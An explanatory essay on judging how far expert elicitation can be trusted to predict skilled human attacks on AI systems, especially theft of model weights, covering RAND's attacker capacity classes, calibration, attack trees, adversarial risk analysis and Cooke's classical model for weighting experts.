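# How reliable expert judgement is for predicting skilled human attacks on AI systems

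## What experts are asked about attacks on AI systems

Few attacks on AI systems by capable humans are on record in usable detail, so security practitioners who advise on protecting these systems often have to judge what such attackers would do. Companies and governments build these judgements into threat models, which state who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and which routes they would take. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining such judgements, usually as probabilities or ranges, with reasons. How far to trust the results in this field is an open question, partly because "what would attackers do?" covers several questions, each of which needs its own kind of check.

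Suppose a company has trained a large language model and can afford one major security improvement this year. It fears the theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. One proposal is to guard against bribed staff by running background checks and reducing the number of people who can access the weights on their own. The other is to guard against software exploits by patching faster and keeping the weights on a storage network with no link to the office network. The company has no record of either kind of attack.

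Published cases help only a little. A study of who could steal model weights by RAND (2024), an American research institute, lists both routes among 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at a target. Its examples of bribed or persuaded insiders are a Cuban agent in the US intelligence community, an FBI employee who claimed to have spied for money, and two Navy sailors. None of them worked for an AI company. So the company turns to experts, but "which is the bigger threat?" is a poor question to ask them, because one expert will answer with what an attacker could do and another with what attackers usually do.

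### What an attacker can go after

Anyone who can send inputs to a model can attack it by looking for inputs that it misreads, copying its behaviour from its answers, or working out whether a particular record was in its training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners how much access outsiders had to their systems. About a third (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, and a quarter (25.1%) gave no access.

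An AI model runs inside an application, where ordinary code feeds it inputs and acts on its outputs. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) described attacks they had developed with full access to deployed products that had millions of users. The weak points were often in the code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them.

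Attackers can also act even earlier, by altering training data to degrade the model (poisoning) or plant a hidden trigger in it (a backdoor). In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of practitioners said outsiders could not reach their training data. But 48.1% took models from third parties and trained them further, so a model that someone else had tampered with could still end up in their product.

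The weights are a very large file. A thief who copies it avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 according to RAND, and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Finally, an attacker can target the company itself by bribing, threatening or deceiving its staff, or by getting hired. Staff also know secrets that aren't stored on any server. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valuable training technique can leak in a brief conversation. A real operation will usually involve several of these targets. For example, an attacker might bribe an employee for the password to a server that holds the weights.

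### What "skilled" means

An attacker's skill consists of expertise, money, time, starting access and risk tolerance. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which many later studies have used. The figures for each class are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with some professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
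| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover |
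| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

OC3 includes both the criminal gang that needs an exploit to get in and the resentful researcher who already has access. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. This makes sense for planning a budget, but it doesn't help the company in the example choose between the two defences.

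The table has no separate column for risk tolerance, so experts have to guess how much risk a group will take, which can differ even between groups with equal budgets. These guesses can be skewed by a predictable tendency to overestimate the risk to the attacker. For example, people without experience of recruiting informants tend to think that a bribe exposes the briber, since the employee may report it. RAND argues that the recruiter can pose as someone else and invent a harmless purpose, which makes the approach safer and more likely to work.

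### Five kinds of judgement

The company could put at least five different questions to its experts.

| Judgement | The company's question | What would check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Listing possible attacks | In what ways could someone copy our weights? | A real or staged attack by a route missing from the list |
| Rating feasibility | Could an OC3 group do it by bribing staff? | The share of successes when teams of that capacity try it on comparable systems |
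| Estimating effort | How many hours and dollars would it take? | Logs of time and spending, including those of teams that fail |
| Predicting choice | Which route would the group take? | The routes that attackers with a free choice actually take |
| Estimating frequency | How many attempts a year do firms like ours face? | A count over a fixed period in a known set of firms, corrected for missed attempts |

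A single attack missing from the experts' list of possible attacks shows that the list is incomplete, but even many years without such an attack do not show that it is complete. Testing a feasibility rating takes repeated trials, since a single team may fail only because it is weak or unlucky.

It is also easy to confuse whether attackers could succeed with whether they would choose to try. The feasibility score that RAND gave its experts is the likelihood that a single operation succeeds. By definition, it covers whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. A low score may therefore mean that the attacker is unable to succeed or unwilling to try. A staged attack can test ability, but it provides very little evidence about willingness because the testers attack on instruction.

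Effort is an older concept in computer security, where it is called "work factor", meaning the resources an attacker must spend to get through. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt even when they knew every component of the system, so an estimate that leaves out failed attempts will be too low. When the attacker is a state, developing an exploit from nothing can cost many times as much as using one that its intelligence service already has, and an expert asked "what would this cost?" may have either figure in mind.

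Researchers who know a clever attack well may expect attackers to choose it. Evtimov and colleagues judged in 2020 that attacks much cruder than those in the academic literature were more likely and just as hard to stop. Grosse and colleagues cite a review in which the attacker could change 10 to 30% of the training data in 13 of 16 papers on poisoning. Few practitioners in their survey drew that share of their data from public sources. Most of those who answered used either less or much more.

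The frequency of successful attacks depends on the number of attempts as well as each attempt's chance of success. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) separately estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage from each success. Estimating these separately can reverse the company's decision. Suppose its experts give a bribery attempt a 5% chance of success and a software exploit 20%, so the exploit looks worse. If the company faces ten independent bribery attempts a year and only one serious exploit attempt, the chance that at least one bribe works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, twice the figure for the exploit. A company that relied on feasibility ratings alone would therefore spend its money on the wrong threat, even if the ratings were perfect.

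### Agreement, consistency, calibration and truth

Agreement, consistency, calibration and truth are easy to confuse when assessing experts' answers. Experts agree when their answers are close together. An expert is consistent if they give the same answer when asked the same question again later, with no new information. An expert is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability occur. An individual claim is true if it fits the facts.

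This invented panel does well on the first two properties and badly on the rest. Eight security engineers estimate the chance that a hired team of two can copy a dummy weights file from a company's servers within 30 days, and all eight answer between 5% and 10%. Three months later the organisers repeat the question and get nearly the same numbers. Hired teams then try it at twenty similar companies and succeed at nine. If the true chance were 10% and the outcomes were independent, the probability of nine or more successes would be less than one in ten thousand. All eight engineers had pictured an attack on the main storage server, but the teams went in through a contractor's backup copy. The engineers agreed closely because they pictured the system in the same way, so adding eight more with the same training would have made the panel look more certain but would not have made its estimate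 more accurate.

Good calibration also has limits. An expert who gave all twenty companies a 45% chance of being successfully attacked would have been perfectly calibrated on that set, because nine of them were, but those forecasts would not have shown which nine. A company that wants to know about its own servers needs an expert who can also distinguish companies at higher risk from those at lower risk.

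A small test by Murray and colleagues shows how easily agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three, and they took this as a sign that the review process worked. His objections show that he read carefully and that his views were closer to the original numbers than to the false ones, but not that the original numbers were right.

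### Why there is so little to check against

Victims of attacks have reasons not to disclose them. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology, but not into the systems where the company builds and houses its models. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, executives told staff and the board that April. They did not inform law enforcement, and they did not tell the public on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, and Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed it before then.

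*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of incidents, with entry counts for July 2026. Most of them rely on press articles instead of reports from the victims, and many mix attacks with ethical failures that involved no attacker. The largest, run by the OECD, has more than 16,600 entries, while the only one built on anonymous reports has 32.

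Other attacks go unreported because nobody notices them. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a record of detected attacks will understate the most capable attackers. Records are also incomplete because vendors sometimes fix flaws quietly, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies. Practitioners may not know how likely they are to miss an attack. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice one. The answers were scattered around 50, with quartiles near 25 and 75, and the researchers discarded the question as uninformative.

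The limited evidence available goes out of date quickly. Grosse and colleagues collected their answers between April and July 2023 and call the result a momentary picture. The list of 44 attack vectors that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in 2026 includes leaks through AI coding assistants, which had no separate entry in RAND's 2024 list. Experts' experience also goes out of date, and someone who has spent a career breaking into corporate networks may never have attacked a training pipeline.

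The record may also be short because attacks are rare. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of exposed systems in their sample may help explain why researchers have found so few incidents. Only 4.7% of their practitioners gave outsiders access to both training data and inputs, which a standard backdoor attack needs. A company cannot tell from an empty incident log alone whether nobody has tried an attack or somebody has succeeded without leaving a trace.

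### Attackers of AI and attackers who use AI

Much of the evidence that looks relevant is about people using AI to attack banks, hospitals or private persons, not about attacks on AI systems. Bieringer and colleagues separate the two. They use "AI security incident" only for events that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and lead to harm, and they record offensive uses of AI in a separate column. Misuse accounts for a large share of public incident data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, uses data on 9,001 incidents, of which 3,828 (43%) involve malicious actors and misuse. The records for 1,706 of those 3,828 name no AI company or other AI actor.

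The two groups are harder to separate because they share vocabulary. Murray and colleagues study attackers who use AI, but describe them with the OC1 to OC5 classes that RAND devised for attackers who try to steal weights. Two estimates can therefore both refer to OC3 attackers but concern quite different targets.

Some of this evidence applies to the theft of model weights, as does evidence from ordinary corporate networks. If criminals get into a bank by sending its staff AI-written e-mails, a company that holds model weights can learn something about how attackers might first get in, since its office network probably resembles the bank's. The attack wouldn't show whether a thief could move terabytes of weights out unnoticed, or what one of the company's own engineers would want in return for helping.

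## Writing questions about attackers that can be answered

"Could criminals steal our weights?" has no right answer until the company says which criminals, how long they have and what counts as stealing. Two experts with identical beliefs could answer 5% and 60% because one is thinking of a single bribe to one engineer and the other of a gang that spends a year trying every route. The average of their answers would not be an estimate of either attack's chance of success.

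### What a question has to fix

A question about whether attackers could succeed has to specify seven things. The table uses invented details to show how the company might make each one more precise.

| What to fix | Loose wording | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Criminals | Ten experienced professionals with $1 million and no state backing |
| Goal | Steal our AI | Copy the complete weights of the company's largest model |
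| Starting access | Outsiders | No accounts, no passwords, no contacts among the staff |
| Defences | Our current security | The controls in an attached description, with security staff free to respond |
| Time allowed | Eventually | 180 days from the first action against the company |
| Number of attempts | An attack | Any number of attempts, by any route, within the 180 days |
| Success | A breach | A complete, usable copy outside the company's control, whether or not anyone notices |

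The company can then ask how likely such a group is to succeed once it has decided to attack. This condition stops experts from mixing ability with willingness. RAND's feasibility score combines the two. In *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, Bryant (2025) estimates only how likely an attack on a weapon system is to work once an adversary has chosen it, and leaves the adversary's choice to intelligence experts.

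Existing frameworks give limited help with describing the attacker. Analysts often record intrusions with the Diamond Model, which has entries for adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim, or with ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), such frameworks organise behaviour that analysts have already observed and do not define classes of attacker. RAND's operational capacity classes fill part of this gap, but OC3 covers both criminal gangs and insiders, so anyone writing a question about it must still specify which they mean.

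Even careful estimates can leave out the period they cover. Bryant, for example, estimates the chance that a spy is among the 200 people who operate a military drone. He starts from 83 confirmed cases in which American military or civilian staff took information out between 1985 and 2017, and from a workforce of two to three million, which gives a chance of about one in a million per person. He raises this to one in 100,000 in case nine out of ten spies never get caught, and multiplies by 200 to get 0.002. He doesn't give a period for this figure, but the arithmetic only works if it is a rate per year. Over twenty years of service, the chance would be about 4%. The estimate is also based on how often staff in general turn out to be spies, so it is little help in estimating how often a well-prepared bribe would work on a chosen employee.

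Organisers also have to specify whether a question covers one attempt or many, because ten bribes that are each unlikely to work can together pose a bigger threat than one exploit that is more likely to work.

Narrower questions take more work, because each covers a smaller part of the risk and so more are needed. In their work on attackers who use AI, Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and kept only the most important. Bryant needed 45 questions to cover every combination of three conditions for a single step of an attack. An earlier version with more conditions would have needed 720, which he judged impractical.

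Questions should also specify the form of the answer. Many security standards use ratings such as "medium". Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, object that people interpret these ratings differently and that very different risks can receive the same rating. Bryant adds that a prediction of 7% can be compared with test results, which could never show that "moderate" was wrong.

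### Fifteen estimates and 169 attacks

*Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) shows how much a single undefined word may matter. The study compared experts' estimates with real attempts during Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise managed from Tallinn. A red team of sixteen attacked computer networks defended by six teams of six to ten people. Before the exercise, the researchers gave all attackers and defenders a questionnaire. Fifteen people completed it, apparently all from the defending teams. They rated their own expertise at 3.33 out of 5 on average, though one claimed none.

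The questions concerned remote code execution, in which an attacker makes someone else's machine run the attacker's instructions over a network. The researchers varied three conditions:

- whether the attacker could use the targeted service as a legitimate user ("access");
- whether the attacker's exploit was for a flaw of high or medium severity;
- whether the machine had non-executable memory, which makes it harder to run instructions that an attacker has placed among stored data.

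This made eight scenarios, and each respondent estimated the probability of success in each. The questionnaire described the target only as "a service running on a machine in one of the blue team's networks". Holm and colleagues reasoned that this description was enough to specify every other condition, because all the respondents knew the exercise network.

They fitted a simple model to the answers:

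P = 62.59 + 14.21 × A + 3.69 × E

Here P is the estimated chance of success in per cent, A is +1 with access and −1 without, and E is +1 for a high-severity flaw and −1 for a medium one. With access and a high-severity flaw, the model gives 80.5%. Non-executable memory had no significant effect on the answers, so the researchers left it out of the model. In three of the four pairs of scenarios, the average estimate was slightly higher with this protection on. The model accounted for about a third of the variation in the answers.

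Only one of the eight scenarios could be compared with real attacks, the one with access, a high-severity flaw and no memory protection. Monitoring software raised about three million alarms during the exercise. The researchers kept the roughly 19,000 that came from the attackers' machines and matched remote code execution. They then merged alarms that involved the same attacker and service and came less than 30 seconds apart, which left 169 attempts. The red team's screenshots and the observers' logs showed that 56 of the attempts (33.1%) succeeded.

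| System | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| External firewall | 9 | 7 | 77.8% |
| Customer portal | 16 | 9 | 56.3% |
| Public website | 40 | 17 | 42.5% |
| E-mail | 23 | 8 | 34.8% |
| News | 21 | 5 | 23.8% |
| Historian (process data) | 42 | 9 | 21.4% |
| DNS and time server | 18 | 1 | 5.6% |

Taken at face value, all fifteen respondents overestimated the attackers' chances in this scenario, with estimates ranging from 50% to 99%. They also expressed more confidence about this scenario than about any other, although the differences were small.

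But the questionnaire did not specify whether "an attack" meant one run of one exploit or a series of runs with adjustments in between. If each run has a 33.1% chance of success, four independent runs have a 1 − 0.669⁴ = 80% chance of at least one success, almost exactly the model's figure. Allowing for differences between systems, it takes slightly more runs to match the model: for a system picked at random from the table, five runs give about 79% and six give 82%. The red team made nearly five attempts per machine, counting seven systems in each of five networks. The researchers excluded the sixth network because its defenders had blocked all traffic. So respondents who had the whole exercise in mind might have been roughly right.

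The wording could therefore explain the gap, but Holm and colleagues do not report what respondents meant by "attack", so it is unclear whether it does. Repeated runs are also rarely independent, because an exploit that fails against a patched machine will usually fail again. The researchers note that if an attack means a whole series of runs, the success rate was 100%, as every system was compromised at least once. That figure is too high, because the table combines results from five networks. It lists only one success against a DNS server, so at most one of the five teams had its DNS server compromised.

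Holm and colleagues give three other possible explanations. The respondents may have pictured the external firewall, where the observed rate was close to their estimate, though the researchers doubt this because the answers varied so widely. Some respondents may not have been experts. Conditions missing from the questionnaire may also have mattered a lot. The table supports this last explanation, since the seven systems looked almost the same on the three chosen conditions but had very different success rates.

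The respondents named five missing conditions, such as system monitoring and software updates, and no two people named the same one. In *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, an earlier paper that reported only the estimates, the same researchers took this lack of overlap as a sign of high validity, but they dropped that remark once they had the attack data.

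The question also did not specify how skilled the attacker was. Respondents had to assume that they would carry out the attack themselves, so the attacker's assumed skill varied between respondents, while the real attacks came from a specialist team.

The observations also have weaknesses. The researchers did not know for each attack whether the attacker had access to the service. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the model still predicts 52% for attacks without access. They also could not count attempts launched from machines the red team had already captured, but successes from those machines may have entered the logs, which would make the observed rate too high. A different merging window would have changed the figure of 169. The results come from one exercise and one red team, on systems as old as Windows 2000, and Holm and colleagues do not expect them to hold for other networks.

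### Breaking an attack into steps

Organisers can also make a question more precise by splitting it into steps. To steal weights, an outsider might have to get into the office network, gain wider permissions, reach the storage servers, copy the file and send it out before anyone intervenes. Experts estimate each step, and the organisers combine the estimates.

Bryant does this with attack trees, diagrams that start from a loss and branch down into the actions that could cause it. If an attacker needs every action on a branch, Bryant multiplies the probabilities. In his drone example, an adversary has a 0.01 chance of controlling a component and a 0.45 chance of then sending a false navigation message, so the chance of both is 0.0045. If any one of several independent actions would be enough, he multiplies their chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1.

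Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps compounds any error that the steps share. Five steps at 0.7 each give a 17% chance of overall success, while five steps at 0.8 give 33%. Few experts could justify choosing 0.7 over 0.8 for any single step, yet using 0.8 throughout roughly doubles the result. With ten steps, the same difference nearly quadruples it, from 2.8% to 10.7%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but an expert who overrates the defenders' alertness will probably do so at every step.

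The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose half of all attacking teams are strong and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, and the other half are weak and succeed with probability 0.5. The average for each step is 0.7, so multiplying the averages for five steps gives 17%. But the strong teams complete all five steps 59% of the time and the weak ones 3%, so the true average is 31%. Organisers can avoid this error by asking for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. The estimates should then rise along the chain, because the teams that reach the later steps are mostly strong.

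Leaving out a route also makes the total too low. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one works, but if there are two more such routes that nobody listed, the true figure is 41%.

Murray and colleagues give arguments for and against splitting a question about an attack into smaller ones. Small questions are easier to answer because the expert doesn't have to weigh many factors at once, and the separate answers show which step holds attackers back most. But a detailed model leaves out routes that an experienced person might have allowed for without naming them. Experts may also picture a different method at each step, so the combined estimate may not match any attack that could happen.

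They handle this with a set of working rules. They split a step into parts until an expert can estimate each one. They leave out any step an attacker could skip, and avoid steps whose outcome would change the attacker's path or that repeat an earlier cause of failure. They stop splitting when choosing the parts would add more error than making a single overall estimate. This often happens when data exist on how a step ends but not on how attackers carry it out.

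These rules are sensible, but there is little direct evidence that they make estimates of attacks more accurate. Bryant cites research, mostly from other fields, in which simple models built from experts' answers outperformed the same experts' direct judgements, but he leaves tests on real, complex systems to future work. Murray and colleagues say that data on harm from AI are too scarce to validate their models easily. Easier agreement on small questions would not show that the estimates are accurate either. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they disagree about the model the organisers chose to join the steps.

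### Working out what an attacker would choose

Splitting an attack into steps helps predict whether it would work, but not which attack a group would choose. Experts have a poor record at predicting such choices directly. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 novice forecasts for eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and more experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones.

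In adversarial risk analysis, experts answer questions about the attacker's goals and beliefs instead of predicting the attacker's choice directly, and the choice is then calculated from their answers. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) set out the method in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*. It is an alternative to classical game theory, which usually assumes that each side knows what the other wants and believes. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that attackers hide this information. They add that game theory tends to lead to expensive defences because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible.

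The analyst lists the attacker's options and asks experts what the attacker would gain from each, what resources it would take, and how likely the attacker thinks it is to work. The experts answer with ranges or probabilities because they are unsure. The analyst then draws many combinations of values from these answers and works out the attacker's best option for each. The share of combinations in which an option is best is the estimated probability that the attacker will choose it.

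An invented example shows the arithmetic. A group that wants a company's weights believes that bribery succeeds with probability 0.3 and costs $2 million, and that a software exploit succeeds with probability 0.1 and costs $0.2 million. If the weights are worth V million dollars to the group, its expected gains in millions are:

- bribery: 0.3V − 2
- exploit: 0.1V − 0.2
- no attack: 0

The exploit is better than doing nothing when V exceeds 2, and bribery is better than the exploit when V exceeds 9. The experts don't know V, so they give a range and treat every value in it as equally likely.

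| Experts' range for the prize | Bribery | Exploit | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20 million | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| $0 to $10 million | 10% | 70% | 20% |

The two panels behind these rows agree on everything about security and disagree only about how much the weights are worth to a thief, which a security engineer may be poorly qualified to judge.

The attacker's beliefs matter just as much. With the same wider range, if the group thinks bribery works only 20% of the time, bribery is the better choice only when the prize exceeds $18 million, and its share falls from 55% to 10%. The calculation has to use what the attackers believe, even if the experts have more accurate estimates.

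The method can also show how attackers would react to a new defence. With the wider range and the original beliefs, and assuming those beliefs are correct, the chance of a successful theft is 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.1, or 20%. If faster patching halves the exploit's chance of success to 0.05, some groups give up, but others switch to bribery, whose share rises to 64%, and the chance of theft is still 20%. If the company instead tightens staff checks so that bribery costs $3 million, the chance of theft falls to 15%. The chance staying exactly the same after patching depends on every prize being equally likely, but a company that had asked only how much patching weakens the exploit would have overestimated the benefit.

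This reasoning assumes that attackers know the defences before they choose. Rios Insua and colleagues make the same assumption in their case study of a document-management company with 60 staff and 90 computers. The attacker is a competitor who considers flooding the company's website with traffic to win over its customers. Bribery needs more questions. In *Insider threat modeling* (2019), the employer has to assess what the insider wants, how he thinks the attack would go and how he expects the employer to respond.

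Analysts also can't be sure that attackers weigh the benefits and drawbacks of their options. Banks and colleagues call this "concept uncertainty" and treat it separately from chance and from uncertainty about what the attacker wants. In the example, the experts might see a 50% chance that the group never considers bribery, because it has only ever used exploits. With the wider range, bribery's share drops from 55% to 27.5%, and the exploit's rises from 35% to 62.5%. An attacker may also try to guess what the defender will do, and each layer of guessing adds quantities to estimate. Banks and colleagues say that all versions of the method take considerable effort.

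Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested a simple version of this method. In April 2019 they asked 96 people in Spain about three decisions that might be made in the next 30 days, such as whether Theresa May would call an election. Participants first estimated the probability directly. They then estimated the lowest chance of winning at which May would call an election and her actual chance of winning, before answering the first question again. The researchers combined the two middle answers using four rules and compared the results with the direct forecasts.

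They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The strictest rule, which assumes that people always act when their chance is above their minimum, did worse than the direct forecasts. The other three rules, which allow for error or uncertainty, did better.

This improvement may have come simply from moving forecasts towards 50%. One of the three successful rules cannot produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%, whatever the participant answers. Poor forecasters gain from any rule that moves their forecasts towards 50%, and Gomez and colleagues found that their rules helped weak forecasters and hurt the best ones. They did not compare their results with direct forecasts moved towards 50% by the same amount, which would have shown whether the questions about goals and beliefs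 added anything. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than a constant answer of 50%. The 288 direct forecasts concerned only three events, none of them an attack, and the participants were not security experts.

The experiment better supports asking for both a direct forecast and its parts. Nearly 64% of participants gave at least one direct forecast that contradicted their answers about the decision-maker. Most people kept their first forecast after working through the parts, but those who changed it improved their scores by 0.05 on average. An organiser could therefore ask for both, show experts where they conflict, and let them revise either.

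Acting out the conflict is another option. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role playing as a forecasting tool* reports that role-players' decisions matched the real decision 56% of the time, compared with 16% for people who gave opinions. The cases included a sit-in by Dutch artists and a contract dispute at an academic journal, and in both the parties dealt with each other openly. A group planning to steal model weights would work in secret, so role-players would have to guess its aims and resources, just as the experts do.

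## Choosing experts and weighting them by measured accuracy

The company could ask penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, or incident responders, who investigate break-ins. It could also ask intelligence officers, machine-learning researchers or former attackers. Each group sees a different part of an attack.

### What each group gets to see

| Group | What they observe | What they rarely observe | When they learn if they were right |
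|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testers | Which weaknesses a small team can exploit, and how long it takes | Bribery, threats, operations that last years | Within hours or days |
| Incident responders | Routes that real attackers took, pieced together from traces | Attacks that nobody noticed, attackers who gave up | Within weeks, often without a firm answer |
| Intelligence officers | How states recruit people and weigh risks | Most operations of other services, the inside of AI companies | After years, or never |
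| Machine-learning researchers | Whether an attack on a model works in an experiment | Human opponents with money and aims | Within minutes or days |
| Former attackers | Their own choices, costs and failures | Other groups' choices, methods newer than their own | Promptly, for their own operations |

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe when experience produces intuitions worth trusting. Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement and Gary Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, so they expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. Fire commanders meet both conditions, since buildings usually give signs before they collapse and a commander sees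 many fires. Long-term political forecasters do not, because events are too irregular. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but develops only under specifiable conditions.

Penetration testers come closest to meeting both conditions when they judge feasibility and effort on ordinary networks. A given software flaw behaves similarly on many machines, and testers soon find out whether their exploit works. They have practised far less on the computing clusters that hold large models. They also learn little about which route a criminal would choose, because the client picks the target and usually rules out bribery.

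Incident responders see what real attackers chose, but they can draw the wrong conclusions from it. Kahneman and Klein describe "wicked" environments, in which people learn false intuitions from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them. A responder who always searches the e-mail system first could be misled in a similar but milder way. They will find many break-ins that began with an e-mail, and each one will strengthen their belief that attackers prefer e-mail.

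Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that lists intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and court judges among the professionals who performed poorly despite their experience. But an intelligence officer who has recruited informants has learned whether each approach worked, and may be good at judging whether a bribe will succeed while being poor at predicting a government's plans. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm in most professions.

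Machine-learning researchers can judge how often a manipulated input will fool a model but have no special insight into attacks that rely on a bribed engineer. Former attackers have had prompt feedback on their own operations, but those operations are a small sample, and former attackers willing to advise a company may differ from attackers who are still active.

The company should therefore choose different people for different judgements. None of the five groups gets regular, prompt feedback on which route a state would take to steal model weights. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, so an expert who works through the evidence step by step might still do better than one who relies on a hunch, but seniority is no reason to expect this.

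### Which signs of expertise predict accuracy

Organisers often choose experts by reputation, years of experience and apparent confidence. In *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014) tested how well three such signs predict calibration, using four surveys on different areas of cyber security with 271 respondents in total.

Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with calibration. Respondents who thought they knew more than others also tended to be more experienced, so choosing experts by either measure tends to favour the same people. The only useful predictor was consensus, or how far a respondent agreed with the others, which had an average correlation with calibration of 0.407 across the four surveys.

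A correlation of 0.407 is modest, since it accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in calibration (0.407² ≈ 0.17). Consensus also helps only when the group is roughly right. In the 2012 exercise, taken at face value, the most accurate respondent answered 50%, far below the typical answer of about 80%, so an organiser who selected for consensus would have dropped that person first.

Confidence is no better as a guide. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained confident in each new case.

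### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model replaces these signs with a test. Experts answer the questions that the organisers need answered, along with seed questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. An expert's results on the seed questions determine how much their other answers count. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 panels that had used seed questions, on subjects from volcanoes to option trading.

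For each question, an expert gives three numbers. Suppose the organisers ask how many hours a hired team needed to reach a company's storage servers, and an expert answers 20, 60 and 200. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true figure is below 20, a 50% chance that it is below 60 and a 95% chance that it is below 200. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

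The organisers then count how many true values fell in each interval and divide by the number of seed questions, N. This gives four shares, s, which they compare with p:

I = Σ s ln(s/p)

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. I is zero when the shares match the probabilities and grows as they differ more. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N·I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which describes how large 2N·I gets by chance. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's 2N·I. A score near zero means that an expert with accurate probabilities would almost never get a 2N·I this large.

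Suppose one of ten true values falls in the lowest interval, four in the second, five in the third and none in the highest. Then I = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.075, so 2N·I is 1.50 and the score is 0.68. The table gives the scores for this and other results.

| True values in the four intervals | 2N·I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
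| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3.56 | 0.31 |
| 0, 8, 2, 0 | 5.96 | 0.11 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The expert in the bottom row was badly overconfident, because six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have held about nine. The expert with counts of 0, 8, 2 and 0 gave ranges that held all ten true values but usually guessed too high, as a person might if they thought attacks take longer than they do.

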